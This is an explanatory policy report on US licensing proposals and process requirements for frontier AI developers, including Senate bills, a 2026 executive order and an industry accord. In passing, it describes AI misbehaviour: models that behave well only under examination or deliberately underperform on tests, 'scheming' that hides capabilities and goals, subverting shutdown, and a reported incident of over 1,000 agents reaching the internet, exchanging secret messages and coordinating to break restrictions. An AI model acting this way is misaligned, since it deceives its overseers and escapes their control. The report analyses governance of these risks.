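# Process Requirements in Proposed Licenses for Frontier AI Developers

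## Licenses, process requirements and alignment

A license for frontier AI would be a government permission that a company needs before it can train or release one of the most capable AI models of its time. The government could refuse or revoke it. As of December 2026 no US statute creates such a license, but several senators, think tanks and academics have proposed one. Their proposals mostly tie the license to process requirements, which are rules about how the developer works. The developer would have to document its models, have people attack them before release, release them in steps, report accidents and secure its computers. The proposals rely on such rules because nobody yet has a test that can certify a model as aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend even when no one is watching or testing it. It is still unclear whether compliance would make a model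 more likely to be aligned or would only show that its developer had been careful, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

### What a license is, and what it is not

Of the requirements similar to licensing, registration is the mildest. A developer tells the state who it is and what it is building, and can then proceed without the state's approval. The two overlap in practice because a licensing scheme usually starts with a register. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, RAND Corporation analyst Smith (2024) describes licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body, which then requires them to follow certain practices while they train and deploy their models. The body's power to refuse or revoke permission makes this licensing rather than registration.

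Approval of a single model works more like drug approval. The regulator examines one product and decides whether it may go on sale, and the developer must apply again for the next one. A license can be broader and, like a driving license, cover everything its holder does until the state revokes it. Under voluntary certification, an outside body attests that a developer or a model meets some standard. Customers may or may not care about the certificate, and a developer can still sell without it.

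Under liability, a developer needs no permission to release a model, but if someone suffers harm, a court decides afterwards who pays. Plaintiffs in California, for example, have sued OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defense for the developer. Smith writes that supporters of licensing worry that some harms could be so severe that a remedy after the fact would come too late. Opponents object to the cost of licensing and doubt that regulators are competent to run it. Smith favors licensing but concedes much of this case, acknowledging that sprawling rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies and that an agency without technical skill could still leave dangerous gaps open.

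A license can cover the company, a particular training run or the release of a finished model, and Smith would consider licensing the data center as well. In Smith's hypothetical example, Microsoft holds a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains, and OpenAI applies for a second license to develop a model there and then a third to offer the model to customers. The state could instead grant one license before any work begins, with conditions that apply throughout, or it could require a license only for release and make the developer show that it had trained the model safely.

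The choice determines when the state can intervene. If a developer needs permission only for release, the regulator has little control over a model still in training. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a powerful model from the badly secured computing cluster that produced it, before the question of deployment comes up.

A thief would steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a model. They start out as random values, and training adjusts them until the system can write software or pass a bar exam. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Once weights are on the open internet, revoking the developer's license does not recover them.

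The proposals target frontier models rather than all AI products. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, defines these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition, a model at the frontier one year may no longer be there the next. Companies need to know in advance whether a law will cover their models, so bills often set a threshold based on the computing power used in training.

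### Rules about the work and rules about the model

A process requirement is a rule about what a developer must do while building and releasing a model. For example, a developer might have to let an outside team spend thirty days before release trying to make the model misbehave, and keep a record of what the team finds. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the dates and the record.

There are two other ways to write a safety rule. One is a limit on capability, such as a ban on releasing any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This kind of rule depends only on what the model can do, regardless of how the developer worked or what the model is inclined to do. The other is a standard for the finished model's behavior, such as a rule that it must never try to deceive the people overseeing it, whether or not they are checking. This last kind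 of rule presumably comes closest to what the public wants from a license, but it is also the one that nobody knows how to verify.

Proposals do not always separate process requirements from standards for the finished model. Smith would make licenses conditional on a process requirement, the "verified execution of rigorous evaluations" at intervals during training, before deployment and after it. To deploy a model, the developer would also have to demonstrate that it would behave safely, which is a standard for the finished model. In the same discussion, Smith calls the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy". A license could require the evaluations now, but demonstrating safety depends on a method of proof that did not exist when Smith wrote in January 2024 and still does not exist for alignment.

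A rule's value for alignment also depends on which danger it addresses. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, for instance by having it plan a cyberattack. Misalignment is a fault in the model's own aims that leads it to do something neither its developer nor its user wanted. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, puts misuse in one category and places misalignment and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. (A third category, systemic risks such as mass job loss, plays little part in licensing.) A criminal can misuse a model that faithfully does what its user intends, and a model that no criminal ever uses may still have aims of its own. So a rule that works very well against misuse, such as a requirement to secure the model's weights against theft, can do almost nothing for alignment because it doesn't change what the model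 is disposed to do.

Regulators turn to process requirements because good test results cannot prove that a model is aligned. Suppose two models behave perfectly in the same examination. One has the aims its developer intended. The other has different aims, but has learned in training that good behavior under examination leads to release. Their answers may be identical, so an examiner who has only the answers cannot tell which model is which, although a test can still reveal a fault when a model behaves badly. Looking inside the model might settle the matter, but Smith complained that "we still fundamentally do not understand" the internal processes of complex neural networks. A regulator can instead check records of what the developer tested, who signed off, and how it stored the weights. These records are evidence that the developer took the required steps, but by themselves they do not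 show that the model is aligned.

### The position in the United States

Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills before it, and existing law requires less than a license would. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The group adds that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented them from doing so.

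The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave security and economic agencies sixty days to set up a review of unreleased models and required them to build a classified benchmark of models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to thirty days before other partners receive it, and work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get it early. All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,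 or permitting requirement".

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. The company could not reliably do that, so it pulled both, though a small group of approved cyber defenders later regained access to Mythos. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited set of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

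Critics, including ARI, call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it grants that no single step does. Reddy explains how a voluntary review can become mandatory in practice without any change to its text. Early access is worth money, and the government helps decide who gets it. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to come forward to find out whether its model is covered. Companies considering staying out have also seen what happened to Anthropic. Reddy also considers whether a developer might decline to take part, betting that the government will not escalate, and so make the framework irrelevant, but thinks this unlikely after the events of June.

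In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted, two people familiar with the matter said that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases.

The critics seem right about the government's power but less right to call it licensing. The government has in effect used export controls to take two models off the market and a request to delay a third, and a developer would be foolish to ignore that. But no law obliges a developer to apply for anything, and there are no published conditions to meet. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished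 and that it was unclear which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, whose critique Conner also wrote, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president holding such power in secret, and wants Congress to set out the power in law, with mandatory disclosure and review by courts.

The order is also limited with respect to alignment because the benchmark that decides which models it covers measures hacking skill. Officials can use a high score to judge how much damage a model could do, whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own, but not whether it is inclined to act on its own. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) similarly describes the order as a whole as a cybersecurity and national security policy in which AI safety is far from central.

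The White House's other instrument, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", does mention alignment. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to review the findings of the internal and external auditors. According to Duball, the controls are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model. Staff are also to have enough authority to keep models from hacking into technical systems.

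Nearly all of the accord's commitments concern process. A company keeps its promise by having a monitoring team, an auditor and a committee, and the accounts of the accord mention no level of misalignment at which it must stop. Breaking the promise would have no legal consequences. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported the same day that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it to reporters as a statement of principles. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it was a mistake to put "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to recent cases of models hacking other systems.

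The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force added them at a meeting on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, before anyone had examined a model. The signatories left open the possibility of binding rules, stating in the accord that "over time, it may make sense to codify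 these steps into laws and regulations."

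## What US Senate proposals would require

The White House accord came three years after senators from both parties first proposed a license for AI developers. Since September 2023, senators have published two frameworks centered on a license and proposed five bills. Only one of the bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. The other four would require developers to run tests, hand over the model or report on their work. Of those four, only S.5616 clearly lets an official stop a release based on test results.

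### Two frameworks for a license

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published the earlier framework in September 2023, when they led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. It proposes licensing companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. It sets no computing threshold and, because it includes facial recognition, applies well beyond frontier models. An independent oversight body would run the licensing system, audit applicants and keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

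To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. These are process requirements. The framework requires a testing program but doesn't set results that a model must achieve. A company could meet every condition with a model that performed badly in the tests, unless the oversight body interpreted "risk management" as a duty to act on the results.

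The senators did not specify whether a developer would need the license before training or only before release, or how large the penalties would be. They expected the oversight body and private lawsuits to hold companies liable for harm. The bill that the same two senators introduced two years later did not require a license.

In April 2024 four other senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, proposed a narrower license in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. They wanted public comments by May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) never went beyond a proposal, though AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, wrongly marks it as enacted.

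The Romney framework would apply to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the threshold from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and expected the government to revise the number regularly.

Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to report large purchases and check who their customers are. A developer would have to notify the oversight body before training a model. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being leaked or stolen. Before release, the model would have to be evaluated and the developer would need a license.

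The license would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. A regulator could therefore restrict the release of a model with middling results instead of having to approve or refuse it outright. The tiers also make the choice of risks important. Because the evaluation would consider only the four listed threats, a model with little skill at weapons or hacking could qualify for open-source release, the widest and least reversible kind, whatever its own aims were.

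The senators did not settle who would administer these requirements, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. They proposed no penalties.

### From a license to a power to prohibit

On December 19, 2024, the same four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, or S.5616, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience.

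The office would first design an evaluation and set a baseline for how far a person could get toward creating, for example, a biological threat without a frontier model. The developer would then run the evaluation on its own model. Senator Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. After the developer notified the office and submitted its results, the head of the office could open a review and would have 90 days to complete it.

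If the review found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the official could prohibit release and would have to explain why. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, either of which could take another 90 days. Breaking any of the rules in S.5616 would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

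These penalties are severe, but the bill is less strict than the framework. The framework would bar a developer from releasing a model until it had a license, while S.5616 would allow the release unless the office objected. The office would not have to review anything, and Senator Hassan's office promised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait during a review, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

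The sponsors also dropped the tiers and the duty to give notice before training, which would have given the regulator early warning. Without the tiers, an official with doubts about a model would have no express power to restrict it to vetted customers, and would have to either prohibit it or allow it. This probably makes intervention less likely, since banning a flagship product is a drastic step.

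The office would also depend heavily on the developer's own work. It could request more material, but it would be grading results that the developer produced. The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before the session ended, and it lapsed in January 2025 without a vote.

### Compulsory testing with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), on September 29, 2025. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This makes the threshold slow to update, though it can become outdated quickly as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

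Within 90 days of the bill's enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up a program to test these systems under classified conditions, with red teams as expert as sophisticated attackers. Every developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was built. The government would therefore get much more information than under S.5616, where the developer does the testing and reports the score. No one could release a covered system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the earlier bill.

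After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks and on its safety measures. S.2938 does not require the tests to finish before release, and it gives the Energy Department no power to refuse or delay a release because of the report's findings. A developer could therefore legally release a model that had failed every test, provided it had given the department everything it asked for.

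The bill is better understood as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Its stated purpose is to supply Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights". The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days and update the recommendation every year. It would also draw up options, up to and including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

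As of June 2026, Legisletter's page tracking the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed two bills, and the later one is much stricter. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), on July 21, 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* lists it as introduced that day and still with the Commerce Committee.

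S.5061 covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It sets no computing threshold. A capability test fits the danger better than a count of operations does, but a developer can't tell from the text alone whether its model qualifies. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop the evaluations that determine which capabilities count. Its members would include government appointees and outside experts, some of them from the AI companies.

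Warner's bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. During that period, operators of critical infrastructure could try the model in a secure test environment to see how it might affect their systems. The developer would also have to enter the model in a federal registry, though it could contest this requirement. The June executive order offers the government up to thirty days of early access if the developer agrees, while the bill would make a shorter period compulsory.

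After the testing, the NSA would share security guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The developer could release the model on the twenty-second day without following the guidance. A developer that failed to give the NSA access would have seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving access. If it did not, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the guidance, even though it would have been free to disregard that guidance. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million over a year, which is not much for a leading developer. Failure to register carries no fine of its own.

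Ten weeks later, on the day of the White House accord (September 29, 2026), Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. That procedure fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas did, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would need to have safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents by a deadline. The bill doubles the July bill's access period and replaces advice with enforceable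 standards, though Warner called it "as pared down as possible". Published accounts mention neither a power to refuse a release nor a penalty.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, argued that companies on the way to "the biggest IPOs in human history" would not regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws. His objections matter more because he chairs the Commerce Committee, where S.2938 and S.5061 are both waiting. Warner promised on October 1 to keep pushing but, according to Belmore, expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

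### A ban, a pause and federal approval

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The bill is clearly motivated by fear of misalignment, whereas the Romney group worried about terrorists and hostile states.

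*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

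The ban limits capability rather than imposing a process requirement, and it defines superintelligence very broadly. The term would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that description, depending on what counts as a broad range. The second part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence but much harder to test.

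According to the summary, the agency would set the conditions for approval. The bill would give it stronger power to refuse a model than any of the other proposals, but would not specify what evidence a developer must provide. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

### The proposals against five requirements

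The table compares the proposals on the process requirements that recur in debates about licensing. The proposals differ most on security. The Romney group wanted binding security standards from the start, while Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government collect the weights of every frontier model without setting any security standard for the companies that hold them.

| Proposal | Documentation | Tests before release | Staged deployment | Incident reporting | Security |
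|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Register models; disclose data, limits and safety | Developer maintains a testing program | None | Developer maintains a reporting program | No standard for developers |
| Romney framework, 2024 | Notice before training | Evaluation for four risks | License tiers limit who gets the model | None | Standards against leaks and theft |
| S.5616, 2024 | Reports on safeguards and test results | Red-teaming and a developer-run evaluation | None | None | Federal standards to protect weights |
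| S.2938, 2025 | Code, data, weights and training details on request | Government tests, including red teams | None | Defines incidents but requires no reports | No standard for developers |
| S.5061, July 2026 | Entry in a federal registry | NSA access 21 days ahead | Infrastructure operators may test first | Voluntary | Voluntary guidance |
| Warner's second bill, September 2026 (Roll Call) | Safety plan | Board access 45 days ahead | None reported | Mandatory | Enforceable controls |
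| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Left to the agency | Federal review of the model | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Left to the agency |

Apart from the Romney framework's tiers and the early testing in S.5061, the proposals treat release as a single event rather than a staged deployment. They focus on the moment before release, which suits a danger such as a weapons recipe that a model either can or can't supply, but suits misalignment less well because a model's aims may show only after months of use.

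### Which risks the reviewers could consider

S.5616 would prohibit the office it creates from requiring tests for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The same limit applies to its red-teaming standards, so testers could look for "undesirable system behaviors" only where these relate to one of the five risks. Every two years the office would study new and unforeseen dangers, which could well include misalignment, and report on them to Congress, but it could not require developers to test for them.

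A short list of risks has some advantages. The government already employs experts on pathogens, nuclear materials and network intrusion, and they can compare what a model offers with what a determined amateur could find elsewhere. Nobody can yet certify that a model is aligned, and an office with a vague mandate to check for alignment might delay models for poor reasons. The sponsors also wanted to keep the market open to new companies.

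But the list of risks in S.5616 leaves out the danger that a model might act against its developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, objected to the narrow choice of risks in the Romney framework, from which the bill took its list. The cyber category partly covers this danger, since a model that escapes its developer's control may do so by hacking. Even in that category, though, the bill sets the baseline by what a person could do without the model, so the evaluation would measure how much the model helps an attacker, not whether the model is likely to attack anything itself.

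S.2938 is the clearest contrast. Its program would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines to include a system's hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Finding no sign of these problems would still prove little about alignment, but with access to the weights and training data, government testers could at least look for evidence beyond the model's answers.

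Warner's July bill is similar to the Romney group's proposal in this respect. The NSA guidance required under S.5061 would cover attacks on models and how foreign governments might use models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The word "alignment" appears in the bill's list of attacks that an outsider might mount on a model's safeguards, where it is treated as something that a developer has and an intruder might damage.

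### What release would depend on

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Suppose that testers discover, a month before a model's release, that the model deliberately performs badly whenever it recognizes a test. The developer has kept good records and cooperated fully, and wants to release the model anyway.

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the developer would have a good claim to its license because it has the required programs. Under the Romney framework, the evaluators could refuse or restrict the license only if the behavior cast doubt on safeguards against the four listed threats. Under S.5616, the official would face the same limit and would also have to act to stop the release. An official might argue that a model's deliberate underperformance invalidates its weapons tests, which seems reasonable, but that argument would be about misuse.

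Under S.2938, the discovery would go into the report and eventually to Congress, but the developer could proceed. Under S.5061, the NSA might mention it in guidance that the developer would not have to follow. Under Warner's September bill, the outcome would depend on the standards the AI Safety Board had written. Only the agency in the Sanders–Casar bill would have broad power to withhold approval because of the discovery, provided that its rules recognized this as a reason to do so.

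Three of the seven proposals, the two frameworks and the Sanders–Casar bill, would require a license in the strict sense, meaning a permission that a developer must have and the government can refuse. S.5616 would instead give an official a veto. S.2938 would make release conditional on cooperation, which a developer can always provide. S.5061 would combine registration with compulsory access, and Warner's later bill would add enforceable standards like those that many industries must meet without needing a license.

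### The House bill and the Senate talks

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The text dates from July 22, 2026, a day after Warner's first bill. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI, a broader scope than the last three weeks before release. The title mentions independent evaluation and reporting but not a license.

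The bill that seemed most likely to pass the Senate in 2026 never became public. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been negotiating over catastrophic risks, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce a bill the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. By September 11 they disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September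 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled, though Cruz told the Senate the same day that they were continuing.

A duty of care would let the developer choose its own precautions and then require it to defend them. This helps when nobody knows which precautions work, because Congress would not have to write today's methods into law. But a developer could try to show that it took "reasonable steps" by presenting a record of its diligence, and the secretary would need considerable expertise to judge whether the precautions behind a good record were adequate. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for firmer rules, with binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening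 of state laws.

Other senators were considering different approaches that autumn. According to Roll Call, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested to reporters that the industry might devise "some sort of a certification", perhaps like the international standards for quality management, while Hawley called for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds. In October, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

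## What think tanks and academics would require

The Senate licensing proposals specify little about the evidence a developer would need to get a license. Think tanks and academics have written more about this, and their designs differ mainly in who has to prove what. Some would require a developer to show that it followed a list of steps, while others would require it to argue that the model is safe. Several designs from 2026 drop the license, so developers can release models without permission and the government has to find a fault before it can intervene.

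### Showing that the developer followed the steps

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is an early design that later papers often cite. Its 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of the authors endorsed every claim. The paper proposes a license for releasing a frontier model widely and perhaps another for developing it. To get and keep the release license, a developer would have to show that it meets a set of safety standards. The development license might require the developer to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

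Under the proposed standards, a developer's license would depend on following a procedure for assessing and releasing models. The developer would assess what dangerous things its model can do and how controllable it is, and outside experts would examine the model too. The results would determine the terms of release. If the model showed no sign of severe risk, the developer could release it without restrictions. If the results were inconclusive, the developer would restrict the released model and monitor it closely, and might relax the restrictions after about a year without evidence of severe risk. A developer that could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence would have to keep the model secured and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

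Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the highest-risk activities warranted a license, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged Congress in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) to license models like GPT-4. It suggested that the licensing body examine the developer's engineering techniques for safety and how well they worked, who could get access to the model, and the developer's analysis of dangerous capabilities such as writing malware or replicating without human help. Systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand, would get a quick exemption.

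The Center for AI Policy doubted these steps would be enough. It wanted developers to pay for any harm above $100 million even if they had followed accepted practice, because AI changes so fast that any specific standard of care could be obsolete within a few years. License conditions could go out of date in the same way, so this is a significant concession from a supporter of licensing.

### Arguing that the model is safe

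A developer that must argue for its model's safety is in much the same position as a drug company. In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell asked whether the government could approve frontier AI as it approves drugs. Under this approach, which they call approval regulation, the government requires experiments and bases its permission at least partly on the results.

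Carpenter and Ezell found that a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly. The product being approved is hard to define, especially when developers keep updating a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible harms, which may spread from one system to another. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule the idea out, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems. Alignment adds a further difficulty, since a model, unlike a drug, might act differently because it is being tested.

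Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, is more hopeful about approval regulation but wants much groundwork done before a regulator applies it to frontier models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a version in which the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before development began. They write that frontier models should be released only when the government can assure the public that the models are "aligned and safe". A worried public would probably choose this standard, but without a test for alignment, a regulator who applied it strictly might have to refuse every application.

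In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes dividing the license into three. A developer would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the usual threshold in the Senate bills. The developer would have to submit detailed plans for reducing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting it down.

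Cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data center at that threshold would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the license would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model on their own. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare each product's purposes and the sectors where people would use it. A product very similar to a licensed one would get automatic approval unless it was significantly more capable.

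These conditions mostly concern plans and records. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities would put a heavier burden of proof on developers, and it would apply even to models below the thresholds. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case for its worrying capabilities. The regulator would also ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. Leading developers already use AI to speed up their own research, so the last ban would affect current practice as well as address future risks.

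In "Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale also propose putting the burden of proof on the developer, but for AI in high-risk uses, whether or not the model is at the frontier. Before deployment, a company would have to show that its system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A company can meet some of these with ordinary evidence. For example, an examiner can check a hiring tool for discrimination by comparing how it treats similar applicants of different races. No comparable check exists for a model's aims, so a burden of proof that is reasonable for a hiring tool may be impossible to meet for a frontier model.

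### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

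Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that thresholds based on training compute go out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill from the same year. A law could instead apply only to models that show dangerous behavior, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for it.

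A rule for companies can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor vetting of staff who might sabotage safety systems. It could also help if a company used a misaligned model to build its next one or to monitor its own security, since the misalignment could then spread to systems that seemed unrelated. A license for releases would not cover that model if the company never offered it to the public.

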